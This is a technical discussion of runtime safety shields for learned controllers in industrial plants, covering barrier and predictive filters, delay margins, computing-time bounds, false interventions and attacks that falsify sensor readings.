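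The main practical limit is the size of the game. If a single rule covered two tanks, the game could have 602², or about 360,000, states. With three tanks, it could have about 218 million. Engineers can leave out anything that does not affect the rule, but they need to be sure that it has no effect.

### Barrier filters: the smallest correction

A barrier filter uses a function h that is positive when the plant is safe and zero at the limit. For the vessel, h is the distance to the trip point, or 10 bar minus the pressure. At each step, the filter requires:

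h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that one step can use. If h starts positive, it can shrink but never become negative, so the pressure never passes the limit. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives the continuous-time version, in which the fastest rate at which h may fall shrinks to zero as h does.

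Suppose γ is 0.2 and the filter acts every half-second. In one step, the pressure may rise by at most 0.2 × h. Full inflow raises it by at most 0.2 bar per second, or 0.1 bar per step. If the rise is proportional to the inflow and the valve responds within the step, the filter allows:

| Pressure | Distance h | Permitted rise per step | Permitted inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bar | 1 bar | 0.2 bar | Full |
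| 9.5 bar | 0.5 bar | 0.1 bar | Full |
| 9.75 bar | 0.25 bar | 0.05 bar | Half |
| 9.9 bar | 0.1 bar | 0.02 bar | One-fifth |
| 10 bar | 0 | 0 | None |

If the learned controller keeps commanding full inflow from 9.5 bar onwards, the remaining distance shrinks by a fifth at each step. After 5 seconds it is 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.054 bar, so the pressure is about 9.95 bar and the SIS has not tripped. A larger γ makes the filter intervene later but more abruptly. With γ = 1, the filter would allow full inflow up to 9.9 bar and then shut it off one step later. With γ = 0.05, it would begin to limit inflow at 8 bar.

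The vessel filter passes the smaller of the requested and permitted inflows. With several valves, many different commands may meet the condition. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a filter that solves a quadratic program, an optimisation that finds the safe command closest to the requested one.

The guarantee depends on the model and on h. Suppose sunlight on the vessel adds 0.01 bar per step that the filter's model omits. Starting from 9.5 bar, the pressure would pass 10 bar after 5.5 seconds, even with the filter working as designed. Including the heating in the model would not be enough. Once the pressure came within 0.05 bar of the limit, it would rise by more than the permitted amount even with the inlet closed, so no inlet setting would meet the condition. The engineers would have to give the filter control of an outlet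 valve too, or choose a different h. *Adaptive Shielding* notes that a valid barrier function is often difficult to find.

A barrier filter protects only the limits that engineers write into it. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that no episode on six simulated control tasks violated a protected limit. However, the controllers did violate limits on speed, angle and rate of change that the filter did not cover. Controllers trained with penalties for every limit did not violate them. A pressure filter on a reactor could likewise leave the temperature unprotected, so it makes sense to also train the controller to respect all the limits.

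Most barrier filters check only one step ahead, so they may allow a command that is harmless now but will force a large correction later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds an estimate of the cost of future corrections. In a simulated collision-avoidance task with 100 starting positions, this cut the total intervention cost by about half compared with a conventional barrier filter.

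### Predictive filters: keeping a plan in reserve

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that searches for a safe plan at each step instead of calculating the whole safe region in advance. A safe plan is a sequence of N commands that keeps the system within its limits and brings it to a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. The filter chooses the plan whose first command is closest to the learned controller's. If the learned controller's command can start a safe plan, it passes unchanged.

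The filter sends only the first command and then plans again. If it can't find a full plan at the next step, it searches for one that is a step shorter than the previous plan. The rest of the previous plan is one such plan, so with a perfect model this search always succeeds. If the filter keeps failing to find a full plan, the plan gets shorter until the system reaches the safe region and the simple controller takes over.

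For an imperfect model, the filter tightens the limits for later steps, since prediction errors accumulate. After i steps, the limits are tighter by a fraction:

εᵢ = ε × (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

Here ε sets the size of the margin, and ρ reflects how quickly control can correct an error. The test used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and 20 steps, which shrinks the final safe region by about 38 per cent. The filter also avoids plans that pass through conditions where the model is too uncertain.

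With these additions, the guarantee becomes a probability that the system will stay within its limits at all future times. It requires a valid final region, a system that control can keep close to the plan, a correct bound on the model's errors, and a safe plan at the start. The error bound is probably the hardest of these to establish in a plant, because catalysts age and pipes foul.

In the test, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. The filter's safe region was within 30 degrees of the bottom, at low speed and with the motor off. The controller learned the task in eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as its model improved. Without the filter, the same learning method broke the limits.

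In the later *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution. It allows but penalizes temporary violations of the limits, and steers the system back to where the ordinary filter works. This is useful when the ordinary filter has no solution, but in a plant the temporary violation may be enough to trip the SIS.

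### Tests on reactors and process models

The strongest numerical results for shields come from vehicles, robots and small benchmark tasks. Simulated chemical processes are more like an industrial plant. A common one is the stirred-tank reactor, where liquid flows through a stirred vessel, reacts and gives off heat, and the controller adjusts the cooling.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) models a reactor based on one in a real incident. Above 480 K, a second reaction becomes significant, and its heat can cause a runaway. The researchers trained controllers without a shield, stopping the training run and applying a penalty of 100,000 whenever the temperature passed 480 K. A controller trained this way may have to cross the limit before it learns to avoid it, so the training is acceptable only in a simulator.

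*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) first calculates a reactor's safe region, the largest set of states from which some cooling command can keep the reactor within its limits indefinitely. The learned controller then works inside that region. The approach suits this reactor because the limits apply to only two quantities.

Such regions are much harder to calculate for larger processes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a standard method does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. The Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant, has 52 measured variables. Dividing each into only ten levels would give 10⁵² combinations, too many for engineers to synthesise a single shield that covers them all.

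*DEPLOY-RL* (November 2026) uses this process to test whether learned controllers are fit for use. Each run covers 48 hours of operation in 960 three-minute steps. The tests include 21 standard disturbances, noisy measurements and sticking valves. Besides testing typical conditions, the paper looks for those in which a controller starts to become unsafe. The fallback is a predictive controller designed for an imperfect model, with limits set 15 per cent tighter than the real ones. The paper calibrates its assessment on a separate set of about 500 trained controllers.

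Shields for plants also need to be tested with inaccurate models, because all four designs depend on a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) gives the controller an estimated reactor model whose parameters differ from those of the simulated reactor.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that explicit guarantees for hard safety limits still need significant research. It predicts that learned controllers will succeed by adding to conventional control, not by replacing it. The Yokkaichi controller fits this pattern because it runs alongside conventional safeguards.

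### The cost of frequent overrides

A learned controller can perform badly when a shield often overrules it. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that swings from side to side as control passes between a learned controller and a safety controller. In a plant, a valve might similarly keep opening and closing, which would wear it out and disturb the equipment downstream.

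Zhou and colleagues also calculate a limit on the extra cost. They assume that the learned controller was the best possible for its task apart from safety, and scale the cost of each step to between 0 and 1. Over a task of H steps, the extra cost is at most:

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2

The values ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes at least once, twice and three times. If they are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, the limit is about 6.4 for a task of 100 steps and 22.9 for one of 200, so doubling the task's length multiplies the limit by about 3.6. This is a worst case, and the total cost can't keep growing quadratically because no step can cost more than 1.

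*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) found that shielding greatly reduced scores on one version of a task in which a cart balances a pole. Three shielded methods had a measured safety probability of 1 and average scores of 31 to 65. Two unshielded methods scored 152 and 171, but their safety probabilities were 0.98 and 0.81. On another version of the task, all three shielded methods scored 200 with no loss of safety, as did the better unshielded method. How much a shield reduces the score therefore depends heavily on the task.

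It also depends on the fallback controller. In another test from the same paper, the shield intervened at every step and the system still earned the maximum reward. The fallback controller chose every action, so the learned controller added nothing. If a plant's shield intervenes this often, the owner might as well remove the learned controller.

A shield can also hide a controller's weaknesses during training. Phan and colleagues trained some controllers for an inverted pendulum behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable command, and these controllers learned from the replacements. Other controllers received a penalty for an unrecoverable command, and the run ended safely. After a million training steps, they tested each controller from 1,000 starting positions. Those trained behind the filter produced an unrecoverable command in every test, and those trained with penalties never did.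 A controller trained behind a shield may therefore be unsafe without one, and Alshiekh and colleagues say their correcting shield must stay in place after training.

Overrides can also show where a controller needs improvement. Zhou and colleagues simulated an underpowered car that had to climb a hill and arrive at low speed. The original controller took 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. Retraining it to copy the safety controller's corrections raised the average to 89.3 steps. Retraining that changed the original controller as little as possible raised the average to only 84.9, and the safety controller no longer had to intervene. Most of the extra steps in the first retraining therefore came from copying the corrections, not from meeting the safety rule.

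### Why a plant cannot simply stop

All four designs need a safe state to put the system in. For many vehicles, one is easy to find. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could land, and a group of aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* relies on a simulated car being safe once it has stopped, so a filter can check whether the car could still stop in time. That filter had no safety violations. A neural-network filter reduced violations but had no guarantee.

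Some industrial systems have an equally simple fallback. *BALLAST* (2026) puts a shield around a learned program that keeps changing a plant's network configuration to confuse intruders. If the shield rejects a change, the old configuration stays in place for one more interval, and the only loss is one chance to confuse an intruder. Without the shield, the program caused up to 12 violations per episode early in training and two or three later on.

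A shield cannot stop a reactor immediately, because the material already inside keeps reacting and giving off heat after the feed valve closes. Holding every valve in its current position could be worse, since a cooling flow that was right a minute ago may now be too low. The reactor reaches a safe state only if cooling, stirring and power keep working while it cools down. The fallback controller therefore has to keep the reactor safe throughout the cooldown as well as at the end.

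A shutdown also disturbs equipment that depends on the reactor, and restarting can take hours or days. During a restart, the plant goes through temperatures and flows that are rare in normal operation, so the learned controller may have little experience of them and its shield's model may be less accurate. As with spurious trips, a shield that often shuts the plant down could therefore create more risk than it removes.

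The more practical fallback is usually conventional control, with the safety instrumented system (SIS) as a separate layer below it. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer point out in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that even a safe recovery controller is likely to disrupt the system's task. Returning the Yokkaichi column to manual control, for example, would use more steam and require an operator who is ready to take over.

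The handover can disturb the process. A PID controller corrects for accumulated error. If it runs in the background while the learned controller moves the valve, its correction has no effect and may grow large. When the PID controller takes over, that correction can move the valve suddenly. Engineers prevent this by making the inactive controller track the actual valve position, so that its output starts from that position.

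Learned controllers make the fallback problem harder when they save money by running closer to a limit. If the vessel worked most efficiently at 9.6 bar, a Simplex design that switched controllers at 9.3 bar would prevent it from reaching that pressure. A barrier filter could hold it at 9.6 bar by reducing the inflow, without switching controllers. But if the pressure kept rising with the inlet fully closed, the filter could do nothing more, and the plant would depend on the SIS.

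## Keeping a shield within its deadline

A shield's correction helps only if it takes effect in time. A Simplex switch may need just one comparison for each decision, while a predictive filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. Engineers need to know the longest time the shield can take and keep the plant far enough from its limits to allow for that delay.

### What "deterministic" means

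A deterministic shield finishes within a fixed time and has a defined output for every input, including a missing pressure reading or a command outside the valve's range. It also needs a defined output when its optimiser finds no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines, lists a fallback for failed optimisation and up-to-date estimates of the machine's state among the requirements for a safety filter.

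The learned controller does not have to be predictable. Suppose the vessel's shield passes on a command only if the pressure is below a set value and the command is within the valve's range, and closes the inlet in every other case. Engineers can list everything this shield might do without knowing how the learned controller works. A predictable controller would not be enough either, because a neural network that always gives the same output for the same input can still give an unsafe output or respond too late.

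Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the usual computers in industrial control, suit the timing requirement. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), most PLCs work in a scan cycle, and suppliers design the runtime software to guarantee determinism. In each cycle, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs. If a shield's computing time varies widely, engineers have to lengthen the cycle for everything on the PLC, spread the calculation over several cycles, or run the shield on another computer.

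### The delay margin

The delay has four parts. The plant can cross the shield's intervention point just after a measurement, so a full sampling period may pass before the shield detects it. Messages then take time to reach the shield and the valve, the shield takes time to compute, and the valve takes time to move. The plant keeps moving towards its limit throughout, so the intervention point must be far enough from the limit to allow for all four.

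Suppose the vessel's shield runs in the same controller as the valve output, which makes message transfer negligible, and the inlet valve closes in 2 seconds. At the fastest rise of 0.2 bar per second, the margin is:

| Part of the delay | Time | Pressure rise |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.5 s | 0.10 bar |
| Message transfer | Negligible | Negligible |
| Computation | 0.3 s | 0.06 bar |
| Valve travel | 2.0 s | 0.40 bar |
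| Total | 2.8 s | 0.56 bar |

The shield must therefore act by 10 − 0.56 = 9.44 bar to avoid tripping the safety instrumented system (SIS) at 10 bar. The earlier Simplex example switched at 9.3 bar because its valve took 3 seconds to close. The 0.56 bar figure is slightly cautious because it assumes full inflow until the valve is fully shut. If the inflow fell steadily as the valve closed, the pressure would rise by only 0.36 bar.

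Most of this margin allows for the time the valve takes to close. Halving the computing time would reduce the margin by 0.03 bar, while a valve that closed in 1 second would reduce it by 0.2 bar. Moving the shield to a separate computer, with 20 milliseconds of transfer in each direction, would add less than 0.01 bar.

The compressor's flow can fall by 1 percentage point every 10 milliseconds, so each extra 10 milliseconds of delay reduces the operating range by 1 point. Suppose sampling takes 10 milliseconds, message transfer 5, computation 5 and actuation 40, for a total of 60. The shield must then act 6 points above the trip line, or 21 points above the surge limit. If computation took 25 milliseconds instead of 5, the shield would have to act at 23 points above the surge limit. Whenever the plant needed less flow than that, it would have to recirculate some of the gas through the compressor,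 which wastes energy.

If engineers know how long the delay is, it therefore reduces performance before it causes danger. If the vessel's shield unexpectedly took 3 seconds to compute instead of 0.3, the pressure could rise by 1.1 bar after passing 9.44 bar, and the SIS would trip. The vessel would be in danger only if the SIS also failed.

There is also a limit to how much delay a margin can cover. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, calculate it for a barrier filter. They tighten the filter's condition by an amount δ, which must satisfy:

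(a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_feas

T is the time from the start of the computation until the new command takes effect. The old command stays in force during that time, and a limits how fast it can become less safe. The filter chooses the new command for a state that is out of date by the time the command takes effect, and b limits the effect of this mismatch. The small allowance κ ensures that the computation starts early enough. The upper limit, δ_feas, is the largest tightening that leaves at least one permitted command in every safe state.

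In their simulation of a spacecraft approaching a target, a and b were both about 0.134, κ was 0.001, δ_feas was about 0.0163 and T was 50 milliseconds. The left side is then 0.0144, so a suitable δ existed, and they used 0.0153. With the other values unchanged, no δ would have been suitable for a delay above about 57 milliseconds.

In a comparison of filters with and without the tightening, the spacecraft stayed within its safe region with both, but the untightened filter temporarily violated its own condition, so its guarantee no longer applied. The tightened filter always met the condition. The result assumes exact measurements and a known upper limit on computing time.

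A filter can reduce the margin by predicting where the plant will be when its command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) takes this approach and treats prediction errors as a disturbance, so better predictions give stronger guarantees. Suppose the vessel's inlet is a quarter open, which raises the pressure by 0.05 bar per second, and the prediction could be wrong by 0.02 bar per second. The shield could then leave the valve there until the pressure reaches 10 − 0.07 × 2.8 = 9.80 bar. It would still have to refuse a request for full inflow at 9.44 bar or above.

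### Ways to bound the computation

The margin depends on the worst-case execution time, the longest time a computation can take on given hardware. Engineers can limit it in several ways:

| Method | What limits the time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Precomputed table | The number of entries | The table can grow very quickly |
| Closed-form filter | A fixed number of operations | It suits only simple limits |
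| Optimiser with capped iterations | The cap | It may stop before it finds a safe command |
| Timer with a fallback | The timer setting | Frequent timeouts leave the fallback in charge |

In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch solved the barrier filter's optimisation problem for an electric motor in advance, covering every combination of measured currents and requested voltages. The resulting table divides these combinations into 127 regions, each with its own simple formula. While the motor runs, the filter only has to find the right region and apply its formula. At worst it searches all 127 regions, so the researchers could calculate how long that takes instead of relying on measurements.

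The motor model has only two state variables. Each region corresponds to a different combination of active limits, and a system with 20 limits could in principle have 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. Many of these can never occur, but tables still become impractical for large systems.

A closed-form filter avoids the search. Suppose the commands u must satisfy a single condition, a·u ≤ b, where a·u is the sum of each command multiplied by its effect. If the requested commands break the condition, the nearest ones that meet it are:

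u − a × (a·u − b) / (a·a)

Suppose the vessel has two inlets that raise the pressure by 0.06 and 0.04 bar per step when fully open. At 9.75 bar, the barrier filter in the earlier example permitted a rise of 0.05 bar. If the learned controller asks for both inlets to be fully open, the formula gives openings of about 42 and 62 per cent, which together raise the pressure by 0.05 bar. The calculation takes the same few multiplications every time. With several limits, correcting for one may violate another, so the filter needs a table or an optimiser.

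Most optimisers improve an answer step by step, so capping the number of steps limits the time but does not ensure that the final answer is safe. Ogri and colleagues assume that an optimiser stopped early still gives a safe command, though not the one closest to the request. An engineer would have to show that this assumption holds for the particular optimiser, or check each answer before using it.

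Gracia, Krupa and colleagues ran an optimiser on a Siemens S7-1500 PLC (*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, 2025). The optimiser was part of a predictive controller, not a shield, but a predictive filter has to solve a similar problem. The PLC performs a fixed number of optimiser steps in each scan cycle and continues in the next cycle if the answer is not yet good enough. This keeps the optimiser from holding up other tasks but does not limit the total time it takes to reach an answer.

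They therefore estimated the total from 1,156 test runs on a simulated reactor, each covering 100 control decisions. With very high confidence, at least 97 per cent of new runs will need no more than 246 steps for any decision. This is useful evidence for ordinary control but weaker than a worst-case bound. A run lasts about two hours, so a decision could still take more than 246 steps once every three days.

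A timer lets the shield use a method whose computing time has no useful upper limit. In black-box Simplex, as Mehmood and colleagues describe it, the decision module abandons a check that takes too long and uses the command sequence it last approved. Control can return to the learned controller once a later check finishes in time. The same rule applies if the controller gets stuck and proposes nothing. The timer should run on separate hardware, because a frozen processor might also stop its own timer.

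In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), getting the next command from a stored plan takes only 0.08 to 0.13 milliseconds because the plan is not recalculated. The delay margin must still include the full timer setting, since the shield may wait that long before turning to the stored plan. A shorter setting lets the plant run closer to its limits but causes more timeouts, just as a shorter watchdog setting on a safety link causes more spurious trips.

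Another option is to replace the exact calculation with a neural network, which performs a fixed sequence of operations. Wabersich and colleagues tried this on a simulated car. The approximate filter took 5.47 milliseconds per step, only slightly less than the exact filter's 5.95, although it could be much faster on hardware that performs many calculations in parallel. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it only brings the system to within some distance of the safe region, depending on the network's error, whereas the exact filter keeps the system inside that region.

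### Measured computing times

Three more sources include times measured on real hardware. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control* (Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann, 2025) uses a neural network to keep a small transport platform floating above a factory surface. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) covers a learned controller for a fusion experiment. *Shield-Loco* (2026) tests a predictive filter that adjusts where a four-legged robot places its feet.

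| Component | Hardware | Typical time | Longest time | Control period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter as a table, Wabersich and colleagues | dSPACE 1007 control computer | 14.5 to 23.7 µs | 28.04 µs, calculated | 150 µs |
| Safety check for seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues | Laptop, 2.7 GHz | 1.5 to 2 ms | – | 300 ms |
| Predictive filter, *Shield-Loco* | External PC | 200 or 400 ms | – | Runs alongside the control loop |
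| Predictive controller, Gracia and colleagues | Siemens S7-1500 PLC | – | 1.98 s | 75 s |
| Neural controller, 2 layers of 256 units, Hartmann and colleagues | Beckhoff industrial PC | – | 137 µs | 250 µs |
| The same with 4 layers of 256 units | Beckhoff industrial PC | – | 242 µs | 250 µs |
| The same with 2 layers of 512 units | Beckhoff industrial PC | – | 478 µs | 250 µs |
| Neural controller, *EXL-50U* | NVIDIA graphics processor | 56 µs | 413 µs | 1 ms |

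The fusion controller finished within 64 microseconds 99 per cent of the time, but its longest run took 413 microseconds, more than seven times the average. A designer who allowed twice the average would not have left enough time for that run.

Hartmann and colleagues ran each network a million times, which covers just over four minutes of operation at 4,000 cycles a second. The four-layer network always finished at least 8 microseconds before its deadline. If overruns occur at random, a million runs without one are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to three per million, or one every 83 seconds. The software runs on a dedicated processor core, outside the ordinary operating system, which makes long delays less likely but does not prove an upper limit on them.

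A measured time also applies only to one combination of program and hardware. The smallest network took 137 microseconds with instructions that process several numbers at once, and 965 microseconds without them. If a plant moved the network to an older processor without those instructions, it would miss all or nearly all of its deadlines.

A program's running time can vary for reasons that have little to do with its calculation. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey with the same main title, lists three: fetching memory that the system has moved elsewhere, requesting new memory while running, and waiting without a time limit for another program. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes software for another fusion experiment that avoids some of these delays by reserving all its memory at the start and not calling the operating system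 while it runs.

Arithmetic can also make timing uncertain. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) discusses a car controller that had to respond every 100 milliseconds. Even on a processor built for predictable timing, analysts could not guarantee this deadline without a special software library, because it was hard to predict how long floating-point calculations would take.

Engineers can avoid much of this variation by building the network into a programmable logic chip. In *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2026), one prediction took 276 clock cycles, or 2.64 microseconds. The same network was about 240 times slower on an ordinary processor and 410 times slower on a powerful graphics processor. Graphics processors work best on many inputs at once, but a control loop supplies one at a time.

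For the vessel, most of the measured times would hardly matter. Even 400 milliseconds of computation would add only 0.02 bar to the margin in the example. If the vessel's shield needed 1.98 seconds, like the optimiser on the PLC, and so sampled every 2 seconds, it would have to act by about 8.8 bar. This would be safe, but the vessel would lose much of its pressure range.

The compressor could use the barrier table or either of the smaller neural networks with almost no loss of range. The robot's predictive filter would be far too slow for the compressor. Its faster version looks six steps ahead and takes about 200 milliseconds, which would lose the compressor 20 points of flow. The version that looks eight steps ahead intervenes less aggressively but takes twice as long. The robot can use such a slow filter because a separate controller keeps it balanced in the meantime.

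The F-16 tests of black-box Simplex probably had a similar problem. Mehmood and colleagues report that their program simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the 2 seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. An aircraft would need faster software or several processors to run the same check in flight.

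*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) suggests leaving the filter out of time-critical uses once the controller has had enough training. This would save time but remove the filter's guarantee where there is least time to recover from a mistake. A controller trained behind a filter can also be unsafe without one, as in the pendulum tests by Phan and colleagues. A simpler filter or a wider margin would be a safer way to meet the deadline.

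### Where a language model can sit

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, so longer answers take longer to compute. A short verdict usually takes between a few tenths of a second and several seconds, or longer if the model reasons first. If the model runs on a remote server, network delays and other users' requests add to this time, and the total may have no firm upper limit.

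Even the faster answers would come too late for the compressor. They could arrive in time for the vessel, but only if the shield kept a large pressure margin. If the model took 5 seconds per answer and checked one command at a time, the margin would be 0.2 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 2.4 bar, and the shield would have to act by 7.6 bar. A simple comparison of pressures would protect the vessel better and take less than a millisecond.

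A language model is more useful where decisions are slow or there is no deadline. Zheng and colleagues recommend using such models as assistants, with a verified monitor and a verified safe controller protecting the system while it runs. For example, a model could read a plant's documents and propose rules for the monitor, which engineers would then check by formal methods. Zheng and colleagues also note that some properties take too much computation to check within the time limits, even with conventional methods.

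During operation, the model could review setpoint changes, as long as the control loop does not wait for it. *Physical AI* describes such an arrangement for robots, in which a local controller runs at a fixed rate on commands that have already passed a check, while a slower model prepares the next ones. In a plant, the existing PID loop could hold the old setpoint until the model approved a new one. If the model gave no clear answer before a timer ran out, the loop would keep the old setpoint.

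The fast shield would still have to check every valve command, because holding an old setpoint is not always safe. Engineers could also let the model tighten the shield's limits but never relax them. A late or mistaken answer from the model would then reduce production but leave the protection in place.

### False interventions

A false intervention, the counterpart of a spurious trip, occurs when a shield overrules a safe command. Because shields check so often, even a tiny error rate can cause many false interventions.

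The vessel's shield checks twice a second, or about 63 million times a year. If it wrongly rejects one safe command in a million, it will intervene unnecessarily about 63 times a year. If the learned controller also proposes five dangerous commands a year and the shield stops them all, only 5 of the 68 interventions, or 7 per cent, are necessary. Operators who see more than a dozen unnecessary interventions for every necessary one may stop trusting the shield or ask to switch it off. A compressor shield with the same error rate and 100 checks a second would intervene unnecessarily about 3,150 times a year, or nearly nine times a day.

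A slower monitor can tolerate a much higher error rate. If a language model reviewed one setpoint change every 15 minutes, it would make about 35,000 checks a year. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it would intervene wrongly about 35 times a year.

Measurement noise alone can produce such rates. Suppose the vessel runs at 9.2 bar and its readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar. The intervention point of 9.44 bar is then 4.8 standard deviations away. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, about 50 readings a year will exceed it by chance. Running at 9.25 bar, 0.05 bar closer to the limit, raises the number to about 4,600, which means about 90 times as many false interventions.

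Waiting for a second high reading before acting can make the shield intervene more often. The extra half-second of delay lowers the intervention point from 9.44 to 9.34 bar. At an operating pressure of 9.2 bar, two consecutive readings would exceed the lower point about 410 times a year, whereas a single reading would exceed the higher point 50 times.

Averaging works better. If the sensor takes four readings in each half-second and the shield uses their average, the random error halves. The average lags behind a rising pressure, so the shield has to intervene at a lower pressure, about 9.40 bar. That is eight standard deviations above 9.2 bar, so noise would cause almost no false interventions. In real sensors, the errors in successive readings are often related, for example when the sensor drifts, and averaging does not remove such errors.

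An overcautious test can cause far more interventions than noise does. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, a learned controller proposes a plan, and a filter accepts it only if it stays within the limits and reduces a predicted cost by enough. In 300 simulated episodes, a strict version of the cost test accepted 35.7 per cent of plans for a vehicle and 4.4 per cent for a robot arm. A version with an adjustable tolerance accepted 98.3 and 97.1 per cent, and no limits were broken, so most of the strict test's rejections were unnecessary for safety. Filtering was still useful, because the unfiltered controllers broke limits in 0.6 to 7 per cent of episodes.

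Control timing can have a similar effect. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. With a fixed waiting time, the shield for a simulated pendulum intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved like a conventional controller.

The harm from a false intervention depends on how the shield responds. A barrier filter might reduce the inflow slightly for half a second, which operators may not notice. A Simplex switch might leave the fallback controller in charge for several minutes. If each of the vessel's 63 false interventions shut it down, and one restart in 100,000 led to a serious accident, the shield would cause 0.00063 serious accidents a year. That is about eight times as many as in the earlier example of eight spurious trips.

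Showing that false interventions are rare takes a long time. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million checks without an error, or 17 days of operation for the vessel. To show that the shield intervenes falsely less than once a year, they would need three years without a false intervention. They can get many of these checks sooner by running the shield on recorded plant data, but only for conditions that have already occurred at the plant.

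## Attacks on what the shield sees and sends

A shield can finish every check on time and still pass a dangerous command if its readings are false. The proof that a shield works covers its own logic and relies on assumptions about everything around it. For the pressure vessel, there are four:

| Assumption | In the vessel example | What an intruder could corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Readings are close to the true state | The pressure reading has only a small error | The sensor or its link to the shield |
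| The model limits how fast the plant can change | Pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second | Another valve that feeds the vessel, or the limits stored in the shield |
| Commands reach the actuator | The inlet valve receives the order to close | The link to the valve |
| The fallback works | Closing the inlet stops the rise | The fallback controller's program |

CISA's 2025 guidance warns that intruders can manipulate an AI system's data, models and software to bypass functional safety measures.

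In the example, the shield acts at 9.44 bar, leaving 0.56 bar to cover its delay before the safety instrumented system (SIS) trips at 10 bar. Suppose an intruder makes the shield's reading 0.6 bar too low. When the shield reads 9.44 bar, the true pressure is 10.04 bar, and an SIS with its own sensor has already tripped. Without the SIS, the pressure could reach 10.6 bar before the inlet closed. Every check passes because the false reading is within the sensor's range and changes at a plausible rate, and the shield finishes its calculation on time.

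A false model has a similar effect. Suppose an intruder opens a second inlet and the pressure rises by 0.3 bar per second. The shield still acts at 9.44 bar, but the pressure can rise another 0.84 bar during the shield's 2.8 seconds of delay, reaching 10.28 bar.

### Random errors and chosen errors

The vessel's sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, so an error of 0.6 bar, or 12 standard deviations, would practically never occur by chance. A small margin or averaging can handle random errors, but neither helps against an intruder who makes every reading 0.6 bar too low.

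Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) point out in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that robust control usually treats disturbances as natural and limited in size. Other methods assume that disturbances follow a known probability distribution. Neither assumption is justified for an attacker, who can choose the size, direction and timing of the error.

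Drone tests illustrate the difference. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, used a barrier filter to keep a drone inside a square area while they corrupted one of its position signals in four ways:

| Corruption | Simulated drone | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Left the area | Left the area |
| Random noise | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Reading scaled down | Left the area | Left the area |
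| Constant shift | Stayed inside (shift of 0.5) | Left the area (shift of 1.5) |

In the test with the real drone, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.75, so about one reading in 22 was wrong by 1.5 or more. Random errors of that size did no harm, but a constant shift of 1.5 took the drone out of the area.

False readings can also mislead the learned controller. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), altered observations are among the most studied attacks on such controllers. A shield with a correct reading can still stop the unsafe commands that result. If the controller and the shield use the same sensor, one false reading can both cause a dangerous command and hide the danger from the shield.

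### Authenticated readings and a hardwired sensor

A message authentication code (MAC) on each reading stops an intruder on the network from changing it, and takes only microseconds to calculate. It does not help if the sensor itself is faulty or compromised, because the sensor then attaches a valid MAC to a false reading.

Authentication needs a counter to reject old messages. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (Cibin, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) describes how a false message with a high counter value can make a receiver discard the genuine readings that follow. The receiver can prevent this by checking the MAC before updating the counter, unless the intruder has the key.

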